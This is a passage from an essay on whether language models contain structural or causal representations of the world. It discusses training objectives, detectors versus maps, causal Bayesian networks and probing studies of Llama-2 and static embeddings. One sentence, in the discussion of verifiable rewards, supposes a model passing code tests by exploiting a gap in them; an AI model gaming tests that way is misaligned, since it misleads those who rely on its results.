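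The other condition, success relevance, is that the system's success at a task depends on how closely the internal structure matches the external one. In Williams's example, distances in a frog's neural activation space happen to match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those neural distances, the asteroids don't help explain how the frog catches flies.

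This condition seems hard for a text-only model to meet. Its inputs and outputs are text, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about an octopus listening to telegraph messages suggests that such a system could never connect the text to anything outside it. If the model's task is to produce the right words, a match with patterns among words might be all it needs. Williams replies that whether such a match is enough depends on how we describe the task.

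Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and few people hear about it at first. A language model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict the most likely next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw". The model's activations are the same in either case, so a researcher cannot tell from them whether the answer was a success.

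Williams borrows Shea's way of choosing between such descriptions. An outcome counts as successful if outcomes of that kind helped to create or preserve the behaviour that produces them, whether through natural selection, by keeping the individual alive or through learning from feedback. This also helps settle whether frogs detect flies or black dots. The disposition to snap at small dark things survived in frogs because those things were food, not because they were small and dark, so a frog that swallows an inedible black pellet has failed.

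For a language model, the relevant history is its training. In next-token training, the loss depends on how well the model predicts the words that come next. If the most likely continuation is false, the model still does well by predicting it, because the loss does not penalize falsehood. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward for further training. The developers may ask the raters to judge whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless, in which case training tends to make false answers less likely because they are false. Williams concludes that a model trained only on next-token prediction succeeds when it predicts probable text, whereas one also tuned with human feedback can have the task of giving true answers.

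The task alone does not determine which structure a model uses. A model that only predicts text might still rely on the real relations between countries and capitals. For example, to continue a passage in the voice of someone bad at geography, it could start from the correct capital and then change it to a wrong one. But it might equally rely on associations between country names and city names, without any structure that tracks the actual capitals.

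### How much difference the training makes

The contrast between the two kinds of training is less sharp than Williams suggests. Raters reward answers they believe are true. A rater who had missed the news about Kraków would mark "Warsaw" as correct, and further training on her ratings would make the model more likely to give that false answer. The model would then be learning raters' opinions much as it had learned writers' habits.

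A defender of the argument could reply that the raters approved of "Warsaw" because it was the capital and they knew it, so the fact helps explain the model's disposition. But writers also wrote "Warsaw" after "the capital of Poland is" largely because it was the capital, so the fact helps explain the results of next-token training too. In both cases, the city influences the model's weights through people.

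Next-token training teaches a model to predict fiction, jokes and lies as well as true statements, because people write all of these. Raters told to prefer honest answers will reject many of the false ones when someone has asked a factual question. Feedback therefore gives truth more influence on the model, but only where raters can recognise it. The effect should be strong for questions about capital cities and weak for questions that most raters would get wrong.

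It is also unclear which stage of training sets the standard for a structure that the model learned during next-token training and kept afterwards. One could say that the later stage preserved the structure because it helped produce answers that raters liked. That explanation would need evidence that the structure did help, and that it didn't persist only because tuning left that part of the network unchanged.

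Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that has to pass a set of tests. The reward then does not depend on a rater's opinion of each answer, which strengthens the case for a standard outside the text. If a model is rewarded only when its code runs correctly, a match between its internal states and what the code does can help explain its success, even though it only writes text. But this applies only to what the program checks. A program that compared answers with a stored list would keep rewarding "Warsaw" until someone updated the list, and a model that exploited a gap in the tests to pass them would succeed by this standard without having written correct code.

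Tool use connects a model more directly to the world. Williams sets such systems aside, but mentions SayCan, a language model in a robot that can respond to a report of a spilled drink by finding a sponge and wiping up the spill. Similarly, suppose a model learned to book travel and was rewarded only when the traveller reached the right ministry. If the ministry moved out of Warsaw, the model would fail if it kept sending people there, even if most people still wrote that the ministry was there.

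However, a model with tools can look up the capital of Poland. Its answers might then stay correct no matter how much a researcher distorted its internal arrangement of countries and capitals. If so, the model would not be using that arrangement for this task, even if it had relied on it before it had a search engine. Training with tools can thus give a model a task about the real world while reducing its need for an internal structure that mirrors the world.

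### Whether structural representations are only detectors

A detector, such as the one in a thermostat, is a state that a particular kind of stimulus triggers and that has a particular effect on later processing. The philosopher William Ramsey argued that detectors only pass on a causal signal, and that calling them representations explains nothing further. Alex Morgan, Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro, and Facchin have all argued that detectors meet the usual conditions for structural representations, which had seemed to be different. If so, the structural theory has not identified a kind of state distinct from detectors.

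Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* illustrates the objection with a cricket that can hear the ultrasound of hunting bats. In the example, a cell in the cricket's ear is either on or off and fires 50 times as often when on, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. The relation between the two firing rates therefore corresponds to the relation between the two sounds. The cricket escapes because the cell is on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't, so the cricket seems to be exploiting a structural correspondence with only two states.

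Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that similarity of structure plays a crucial role in structural representations but not in detectors. They add that detectors only react to a stimulus, whereas a structural representation also involves control that starts within the system. The rat rehearsing a route before it sets off would be an example.

Artiga uses a test from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski and from Shea to separate the cricket from such cases. An injection that made the cell fire 100 times as often in its on state as in its off state, without changing when it turns on, would change the relation between the two states. The cricket would still escape just as often, because its success depends only on each state occurring at the right time. Artiga says the same of a cell that fires at a different rate for each level of light. In a model, we could replace that cell with a list of each rate,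 the light level that causes it and its effect, without mentioning any relation between the rates.

A language model could work this way too. Suppose the later layers contain a separate response for each city, so that (2, 3) produces "125 km from Turin" and (4, 5) produces "365 km from Turin". The vectors would then be detectors, even though the distances between them would match a map of Italy under RSA.

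Artiga doubts that the test is enough to rescue the category, because some very simple mechanisms pass it. A bee that has learned to associate yellow with nectar relies on a link between two internal states, which is useful because yellow flowers reliably contain nectar. If a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, the bees there may learn to associate pink with nectar, and they will do worse once the paint is gone. Success therefore depends on a match between the internal link and a lasting connection in the world, but the mechanism may be just two connected detectors. Artiga then considers stricter definitions, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

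| Condition | A mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|
| The correspondence explains how the system succeeds in using its states | The cricket's ultrasound cell |
| The system also uses relations among the states | The bee's link between yellow and nectar |
| Some component also responds to those relations | Neurons that fire in synchrony when two features belong to one object |
| The system also performs several mathematical operations on the states | An insect that finds food by comparing its view with a remembered one |
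| The system also uses the structure without current input from the world | The rat's place cells before a run |

Shea's account corresponds to the third row. The mechanisms in the lower rows are more convincing as representations, but Artiga suspects this is because of the added conditions, not the structural correspondence. On almost any theory, a system that can plan a route through places it isn't currently in would be a good candidate for having representations. The conditions also don't naturally occur together. For instance, a body clock can keep time for days without daylight, so even a detector can work without current input. Artiga concludes that "structural representation" may not pick out a single natural kind of mechanism.

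Some supporters of structural representations have also become less strict about them. Miłkowski, in *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, argues that Gładziejewski should give up the claim that only structural representations are genuine. In later work, what matters is whether a mechanism can evaluate its own information. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, require that the mechanism can compare several correspondences and detect when they conflict. A typewriter responds to keystrokes in the same way whether the sentence is true or false. By contrast, some programs that read printed text use the rest of a word to guess an illegible letter. To apply this requirement to a language model, a researcher might test whether later processing changes when two internal sources of information about the same city conflict.

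For interpretability, it matters more which of these mechanisms a network contains than which of them deserve the name "representation", because each row of Artiga's table calls for different evidence. A probe or an RSA score cannot distinguish the first row from the others. To show that a network uses relations among cities, a researcher has to change those relations.

### Varying the degree of match

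Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on a real-world structure or on patterns of which words occur together in text. A researcher would edit the activations in one layer to match one structure or the other more closely, and see which edit improved performance more. This requires cases where the two structures differ. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". If the model relies on the actual relations between countries and capitals, edits toward those relations should improve performance more than edits toward the word patterns. A model trained only to predict the next token performs better when it assigns higher probability to likely text, including text by people who think that Sydney is the capital. A model also trained with human feedback performs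 better when it gives more true answers.

Yida Chen and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment in 2023 on two older language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations at place names, then pushed the activations towards or away from the probes' values for the correct location. Pushing them away made the models considerably worse at completing sentences about which country a city was in. Pushing them towards the correct values produced a much smaller improvement, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the models already being close to their best. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would also expect a relation that levels off in this way.

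Williams sees two gaps in this evidence. First, Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the true countries, but neither model had been trained on human feedback, so the proper standard was the probability of the text. Second, they did not test a rival structure, such as the pattern of which place names occur together. Their result shows that the edited directions affect the models' answers, but not whether they do so because they match the Earth's surface or because they match the way people write about it.

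A graded edit can give a more specific prediction than "performance gets worse". In the invented two-unit layer, Turin is at (1, 2), Milan at (2, 3) and Venice at (4, 5). Suppose the model has to classify Milan as nearer to Turin or to Venice, and a researcher gradually moves Milan's vector towards Venice's. If later layers compare the distances, the answer should change when the vector passes (2.5, 3.5), the midpoint between Turin and Venice. A model with a separate stored response for each city may also change its answer, but there is no reason to expect the change at that point. One change at the predicted point could be luck, so the researcher can repeat the test with many other sets of cities.

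She should also make edits that change the activations without changing the match. For example, rotating the whole activation space does not affect the RSA score, but the weights of the later layers stay fixed, so those layers may no longer process the rotated vectors correctly. If performance collapses, matching distances are not enough for the model to succeed, and she has to find out which relation the later layers respond to, such as the order of the cities along one direction.

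## Representation as an internal causal Bayesian network

Some theorists hold that internal states represent the world by forming a causal Bayesian network that mirrors the world's causal relations. Unlike distances, which are the same in both directions, causal relations run one way, as when rain leads people to open umbrellas. Judea Pearl and others developed causal Bayesian networks to calculate both what we can infer from observing something and what would happen if we changed it.

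### Observing and intervening

Imagine a hotel where each room has a lamp, and a lever on the corridor wall outside. Let A be 1 if a room's lever is up and 0 if it is down, and let B be 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. A guest who walks the corridors every night, looking but never touching, finds that

P(A=1) = 0.5, P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.9, P(B=1 | A=0) = 0.1.

The second figure is the probability that a lamp is on given that its lever is up. The lever might be a switch that controls the lamp, or an indicator that the lamp's circuit moves.

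A causal Bayesian network consists of a directed graph and a set of probabilities. The graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The probabilities give the chance of each value of a variable, given the values of its direct causes, which are called its parents. Multiplying them gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

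P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

If the levers are switches, the graph is A → B, and the probability that a lever is up and its lamp is on is P(A=1) × P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If they are indicators, the graph is B → A. Half the lamps are on, and 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 of those have their levers up, so P(B=1) × P(A=1 | B=1) is again 0.45. The two graphs also give the same probabilities for the other three combinations, so the guest can't tell them apart just by looking, no matter how long she watches.

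She can find out by pushing levers up herself. Pearl writes this as do(A=1), meaning that something outside the system sets A to 1. To calculate the effect, we remove the arrows into A, delete the factor for A from the product and leave the other factors unchanged. If the levers are switches, this gives P(B=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.9. If they are indicators, pushing one does not affect the lamp, and the probability stays at P(B=1) = 0.5.

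Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent, and we cannot tell them apart by observing those independences. The two hotel graphs are equivalent because neither implies any independence. If we add a third variable, C, for whether moths gather at the window, the chain A → B → C implies that once we know whether the lamp is on, the state of the lever doesn't help us predict C. The reversed chain implies the same thing, as does a graph in which the lamp affects both the lever and the moths. A chain of ten variables is one of ten equivalent graphs.

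Observation can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow. Suppose the lever and the condition of the bulb both affect the lamp but are unrelated across the hotel as a whole. Among rooms where the lamp is off, dead bulbs will be more common where the lever is up. The two causes become related only once we know their common effect, a pattern that none of the three graphs with moths would produce.

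### Counterfactual questions

A structural causal model (SCM) defines each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. With this extra detail, we can use the model to work out what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

Suppose the levers are switches, and an electrician wired a tenth of the rooms backwards. Then B = A in most rooms and B = 1 − A in the rest, which produces the guest's figures. But correct wiring in every room would produce the same figures if a tenth of the lamps were stuck on and another tenth were dead. The probability of a lit lamp would be 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 with the lever up and 0.1 with it down. These two SCMs have the same graph and give the same probabilities for what happens when someone pushes a lever.

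Now take a room where the lever is up and the lamp is off. Would the lamp have been on if the lever had been down? Answering takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened. In the hotel with the careless electrician, this room must have reversed wiring.
2. Change the variable in question, here by setting A to 0.
3. Recompute the rest with the same noise. With reversed wiring and the lever down, the lamp would have been on.

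In the hotel with faulty lamps, the first step shows that the lamp is dead, so it would have stayed off.

| Question | Switches, some wired backwards | Switches, some lamps faulty | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lamp is on, given that the lever is up | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the lamp is on after someone pushes the lever up | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Lever up, lamp off: chance that the lamp would have been on with the lever down | 1 | 0 | 0 |

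The claim that a network has an internal causal model can therefore mean several things. A network that correctly predicts what the guest will see may still be wrong about what would happen if she pushed a lever, and a network that gets both right may still be wrong about individual rooms.

### The brain's generative model

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, finds an internal network of this kind in predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and tries to reduce the prediction error, the mismatch between predicted and actual signals. In this theory, the brain makes its predictions with a generative model, which simulates how hidden causes in the world produce the signals. When someone sees black stripes on an orange background, the cause may be a tiger or a plush toy, and the brain settles on whichever hypothesis is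 more probable given the signals and its prior expectations.

Gładziejewski suggests understanding the generative model as a Bayesian network that resembles the causal and probabilistic structure of the environment. An internal variable for tigers makes stripes, sharp teeth and roaring about as probable as real tigers do. It also affects other internal variables over time as tigers affect other things, for instance by making people run. The model gives each cause a prior probability that reflects how common it is, so tigers have a higher prior probability than toys in a place with more tigers than toys. The resemblance can be partial, since an animal only needs to model what matters for its actions.

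A key usefully resembles its lock without representing it, so Gładziejewski also checks the generative model against the other conditions he takes from maps. The model guides action, because an animal that takes a tiger for a toy will act badly. It predicts input before it arrives, and it may also work without any input, since imagining something activates some of the same brain areas as seeing it, though he admits the evidence for this is preliminary. The animal can also discover its mistakes, because acting on a false hypothesis tends to produce large prediction errors.

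Someone might try to hug a tiger because their model doesn't distinguish tigers from toys, or because poor light led them to the wrong hypothesis even though their model is accurate. The prediction error is large in both cases, so it doesn't show which one occurred. An interpretability researcher whose network labels a tiger as a toy has the same difficulty, but she can test the network on clearer pictures. If the mistake disappears, the network probably does distinguish tigers from toys.

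Gładziejewski also reports a reviewer's suggestion that reducing prediction error necessarily gives a model the causal structure of its environment. The hotel example shows that this can't be true of a system that only observes. A guest who wrongly thinks that the levers are switches predicts the lamps as well as one who knows that they are indicators. But in this version of predictive coding the brain also acts to reduce its errors, and once the mistaken guest starts pushing levers, she will notice that only half of the lamps are on when she expected 90%. The argument therefore depends on the system acting on the right variables. A language model that learns from a fixed body of text doesn't act on the variables it learns about, although the text may describe people who did.

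### Error from the inside and against the facts

In *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, Kiefer and Hohwy (2017) argue that a generative model as a whole resembles the world, and that each state in it gets its content from its place in the network. A state represents rain, for example, partly because it makes the state for wet streets more probable. This makes content holistic, as it was for Churchland. It also allows a network to represent things that don't exist, which is needed to explain how people can plan a route through an imaginary city. Kiefer and Hohwy hold that a generative model primarily represents a possible world, and that whether this world matches the actual one is a separate question.

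They measure misrepresentation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log₂ (p(i) / q(i)).

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

Suppose an animal appears in the fog, and it is either a dog or a sheep. Kiefer and Hohwy's account involves three distributions over these hypotheses. One is the system's working estimate, q. Another, p, is the answer that the system's own generative model would give if it applied Bayes' rule exactly, which is often too hard to compute. The last, c, gives the actual probabilities of the causes. If the working estimate is 50% dog and 50% sheep, but the generative model implies 80% and 20%, the divergence is

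KL(q‖p) = 0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.32 bits.

This is their internal measure of misrepresentation, and the system can reduce it without any outside information about the animal. Once the working estimate reaches 80% dog, the internal error is zero. But if dogs and sheep in fact cause this kind of sight equally often, the generative model is itself wrong, and the external measure is

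KL(p‖c) = 0.8 log₂ (0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂ (0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits.

Only an outside observer who knows the actual probabilities can calculate this error. Such an observer is usually a researcher working with an artificial world whose probabilities she has set. Kiefer and Hohwy expect the internal error to track the external one in the long run, because the world produces the sensory signals that correct the model.

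Their account also offers an answer to the disjunction problem. In thick fog, a system with a single "dog or sheep" state may predict its input as well as one with a separate state for each animal, but over time it will do worse. Suppose the local dogs are about 40 cm tall and the sheep about 70 cm. The single-state system expects one kind of animal, with heights spread around a single average, so it will predict many animals of about 55 cm and meet hardly any. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that the disjunctive state misrepresents the world to some extent, even though every animal in the fog is a dog or a sheep. A researcher can apply this test to a network by asking whether splitting a candidate state in two would improve the network's predictions.

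The two measures don't distinguish causal directions, because they compare distributions without interventions. A system with the arrow A → B and one with B → A give the same probabilities for the lamps when they observe the levers. If c contains only the frequencies that the guest observed, both systems score zero. Kiefer and Hohwy concede that different causal networks could produce the same observations, but consider the chance of this negligible in real cases. Markov equivalence suggests otherwise, at least for a passive observer, since nine other graphs can exactly reproduce whatever probabilities a chain of ten variables produces. A brain can often rule out some of the alternatives because it acts, and because it perceives some causes before their effects.

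Kiefer and Hohwy provisionally require the model's graph to match the world's before they compare probabilities. That would exclude a reversed arrow, but only if we can tell which way the internal arrows point. The natural remedy is to compare what each system predicts under an intervention. Suppose the levers are indicators but a system treats them as switches. When someone pushes a lever up, the true distribution is 50% on and 50% off, but the system predicts 90% on and 10% off. The prediction then diverges from the truth by about 0.74 bits, although the two distributions are identical when no one touches the levers.

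### Whether a generative model is a physical structure

These accounts assume that something in the brain has the structure of the graph. Facchin argues in *Are generative models structural representations?* that no one has given a good reason to believe this. As he reconstructs Gładziejewski's argument, generative models are Bayesian networks, Bayesian networks are graphs, and graphs resemble what they model. But a graph is a mathematical object, and the vehicle of a representation has to be something concrete that later processing can respond to, such as the firing of a neuron.

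Gładziejewski could answer that the graph describes the brain, much as a wiring diagram describes a building. If the brain's states depend on one another in the way the graph shows, then the brain itself has that structure. Facchin accepts that an argument of this form could work, but objects that the evidence for it is missing. The published graphs matched to the cortex show how signals pass between brain areas, and do not model anything in particular in the outside world. This objection leaves open that someone might find the evidence.

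We can inspect every part of an artificial network, and Facchin thinks what we find there counts against the theory. Researchers often say that a network stores its generative model in its weights, but each weight helps to store many things, and each thing is spread over many weights. No weight therefore corresponds to just one item in the world. He doesn't think we can relax the definition to let one internal element correspond to several things, because the disjunction problem would return.

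This argument shows that individual weights are the wrong units, but there may be others. Suppose that a layer has two units, and that their activations are A + B and A − B. Each unit mixes information about the lever with information about the lamp. The four possible combinations produce four different points:

- lever up, lamp on: (2, 0)
- lever up, lamp off: (1, 1)
- lever down, lamp on: (1, −1)
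- lever down, lamp off: (0, 0)

Half the sum of the activations always equals A, and half the difference always equals B. So each variable has its own direction in activation space, although neither has its own unit. Similarly, many weights together can determine how strongly one direction affects another in the next layer. Directions may therefore map one-to-one onto variables, even if there is no such mapping for weights. But Newman's objection returns if a researcher can choose any directions she likes.

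Facchin also objects that activation space is abstract, and that only one vector from it exists in the network at a time. This is a problem for theories based on similarity, because when a layer is processing the word "Turin", the vector for Venice may exist nowhere in the network, so later layers have no distance between the two to respond to. It is less of a problem for a causal account, because if a prompt mentions a lever and a lamp, the network can hold a state for each at the same time, and its weights physically connect those states.

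Against Kiefer and Hohwy, Facchin argues that if the vehicle is the brain's whole causal network, it is always in causal contact with what it represents, so it fails the condition that a representation must be able to work without its target. A language model meets this condition more easily, since it can process a sentence about a hotel without being connected to one. Facchin also points out that if the causal links between patterns of activity are part of the representation, it is hard to see how they can also be inferences that operate on it. One could reply that the interactions between the moving parts of a mechanical model of the planets both represent the planets' motions and calculate them. *Moderate Predictive Processing* is similarly cautious about the brain and concludes that the predictive processing framework's constraints are too weak to settle what generative models represent.

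### Content from function

Some philosophers accept that the generative model represents by resemblance, but use teleosemantics to explain the content of the signals that pass between its levels. They treat each level as a sender and a receiver. On their account, a signal has content because responding to it helps the receiver do what evolution or learning selected it to do, and because this success depends on how the signal relates to the world.

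In a rat that has learned to press a bar for food, a higher level of the rat's model predicts the sensations of pressing the bar. The rat reduces the resulting error by moving until it has those sensations, so the prediction both describes an expected state and directs an action. The error signal sent back up is about the prediction itself, since it indicates how far the prediction was wrong. On this view, resemblance and function each explain part of the system, and neither has to explain all of it.

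According to the proposal, reducing prediction error and representing the world accurately are the same function under two descriptions. This is true of the rat to the extent that its actions test the model, but not of the guest who only looks at levers, because she can minimise her errors even if the causal arrow in her model points the wrong way.

Only part of the proposal transfers to language models. A standard language model has error signals only during training, when they are used to adjust the weights. Once trained, it only passes activations from layer to layer. Teleosemantics could still assign content to the activations based on what training selected them to do, but this again raises the question of whether the task was to predict text or to give true answers.

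### What the theory requires of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each token. Every layer updates these vectors, and a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. To claim that such a model contains a causal Bayesian network, we have to say what the network's variables and arrows are.

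The obvious candidates for the variables are directions in activation space at particular layers and tokens. One direction might track whether the lever is up and another whether the lamp is on. Researchers can look for such directions with probes and edits.

The arrows are harder to identify. One candidate is the causal links between internal states, with an arrow from lever to lamp if changing the lever state changes the lamp state, but the direction of these links depends on the order of the prompt. Influence in a transformer runs from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. If a prompt says that the lever is up and then asks about the lamp, the state for the lever will affect the state for the lamp. If the prompt mentions the lamp first and asks about the lever, the influence will run the other way. Both inferences are correct whether the levers are switches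 or indicators, so we can't tell the arrow's direction from the direction of influence inside the model.

Predictive coding avoids this problem by having two sets of connections. Signals from causes to effects travel down the hierarchy, and inferences from effects to causes travel up. Kiefer and Hohwy can therefore look for the generative model in the downward connections. A transformer has no separate set of downward connections.

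A better criterion is whether the model's internal states distinguish observing from intervening. A researcher could tell the model that the levers in a hotel are indicators, then compare a prompt in which a guest sees that a lever is up with one in which the guest pushes it up. The internal state for the lamp should correspond to a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. If the researcher instead tells the model that the levers are switches, the state should correspond to 0.9 in both cases.

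An activation edit can't replace this comparison, because setting a variable inside the network is different from setting it in the world the network models. Suppose the researcher edits the lever state from "down" to "up", and the lamp state changes to match. The edit may have had the same effect as telling the model that someone saw the lever up, in which case the lamp state should change under either graph. To interpret the result, the researcher has to control whether, in the prompt, the guest finds the lever in its position or moves it there.

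The graph could also be in more than one place. General knowledge, such as the fact that wall switches control lamps, is presumably in the weights, since it is available for any prompt. But the weights can't contain the graph of a hotel that the researcher has just invented. The model would have to construct that graph in its activations from the description, and the weights would supply a general way of using such graphs.

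This suggests a patching experiment. The researcher finds a state that seems to mark the levers as indicators and replaces it with the corresponding state from a prompt in which they are switches. If that state encodes the direction of the arrow, the answer about a lever that someone has pushed should change from 0.5 to 0.9, and the answer about a lever that someone has only seen should stay at 0.9. If both answers change, the edit has probably affected something else as well. Researchers can run similar tests on networks they train on data from known causal graphs, where they know the right answer to every question.

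A less demanding view would look only at a model's inputs and outputs, and credit it with a causal model if it answers enough questions correctly. This view has some merit when the questions are numerous and new. Each of ten binary variables can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 interventions. A causal network in the form of a chain needs only 19 probabilities to answer questions about all of them. A model that did well on a large random sample of these questions would be unlikely to have memorised the answers, so it would probably have a more compact method.

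A model's answers don't settle whether it contains the right graph. Many internal arrangements could produce the same answers, and structural theories are about the arrangement. If a model keeps giving 0.9 for indicator levers that someone has pushed, it is probably not using the right graph to answer that question, but its activations might still contain the graph.

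## The view that text statistics explain the resemblance

A rival to structural theories attributes the resemblance between a network and the world to the text the network learned from. People who write about Turin or Milan also mention the Alps and the river Po, while people who write about Palermo mention Sicily and the sea. A network that learns which words occur together will therefore give Turin and Milan similar vectors and put Palermo further away. The vectors will then roughly resemble a map, even if the network has learned only about words.

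The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". His remark applies to time as well as space, because writers describe people from the same century in the vocabulary of that century. It may also explain the match between colour words and colours. Researchers can test this view with static embeddings, which record only which words occur together. If the view is right, these embeddings should produce much the same maps and timelines as a language model.

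### The octopus

The view also has a philosophical version. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form (the signs of a language without what they stand for) "has a priori no way to learn meaning". In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding patterns, and it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one of the islanders itself, with replies that resemble those the other islander would have sent. But because the octopus has never come across a coconut, it cannot connect the signal for "coconut" with the object.

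The argument includes a prediction, described by Guerzhoy (2024) in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, that the octopus will fail when the islander asks something complicated enough. This prediction has held up poorly, since language models now answer many complicated questions. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on it, because one can always say that the octopus has learned more patterns. Another reply, in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023), is that models trained on images as well as text do connect to the world outside language, but this doesn't apply to models trained only on text.

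Structural theories offer a different reply, because a structural correspondence requires no causal or informational contact with the world. Williams points out that the thought experiment is strongest if only such contact can connect a state to the world. Suppose the islanders often describe their walks, and the octopus's internal states for "cave", "spring" and "beach" end up arranged like the places. As with the colour words, those states might match the island only because they match the messages. We have to look at real networks to find out which match matters.

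### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

The best-known evidence for a map inside a language model comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six datasets: 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States, 19,838 in New York City, 37,539 historical figures, 31,321 songs, films and books, and 28,389 newspaper headlines. They ran each name or headline through Llama-2, a family of language models from 2023, and recorded the activations at its last token. Then they trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of each place, the year each historical figure died, and the date of each work or headline.

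They scored the probes on names outside the probes' training data, using

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than that has a negative score.

| Model | World | US | New York | Year of death | Songs, films and books | Headlines |
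|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned more than superficial statistics and had some basic ingredients of a world model, though not a causal one.

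They also described how the probe might create the map. Suppose the network has a separate direction in activation space for each country, which encodes only whether a place is in that country. A probe could multiply each direction by the latitude of the middle of that country and add up the results. It would place Turin, Milan and Venice all in the middle of Italy, which is accurate enough for a high score on a map of the world. The countries' locations would then come from the probe, since the network would encode only which country each place is in.

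To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing would give 50%. For Llama-2-70B, the figure rose from about 7% to 16% for places in the left-out countries. The probe tended to put these countries in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because the network could still have membership features for larger regions.

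### The same probes on static embeddings

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static embeddings in place of Llama-2's activations. He used the same places and historical figures, split the names into the same training and test sets, and trained the same kind of probe. For names of several words, he averaged the words' vectors. Probes on three widely used sets of embeddings (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText) reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for place and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Fixed associations between words therefore account for about half of the variation in the places' locations and the people's years of death.

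Some of the words that help predict longitude in these results have little to do with geography. Places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while places further west have vectors closer to those of American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue".

Llama-2 still did much better, with R² of 0.88 to 0.91 for place and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. To find out what the difference consisted of, Barenholtz ran Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, himself and compared them with a hypothetical predictor that is given each place's country and always outputs the average location of places there. This predictor reaches R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2. A similar predictor that is given only the century of each person's death scores almost exactly 1. So R² on these data mostly measures whether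 a probe gets the country or century right, and a high score doesn't require a detailed map or timeline.

In a more demanding test, he subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true locations, then correlated the remainders. A probe that put every Italian city in the middle of Italy would score zero. The correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude for Llama-2, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no correlation exceeded 0.12, whether from a language model or from word embeddings.

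Averaged word vectors also can't show whether "Victoria" is a queen, a lake or an Australian state. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it shares links with. The next table covers only the names that have such a vector. Where a cell has two figures, they are for latitude and longitude.

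| Source of the vectors | R², place | Correlation within countries | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

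The article vectors match Pythia's R² for place and come close to Llama-2's for year of death, even though no network processes the name. Barenholtz concludes that decoding a property from a model's activations cannot by itself show that the model represents the world.

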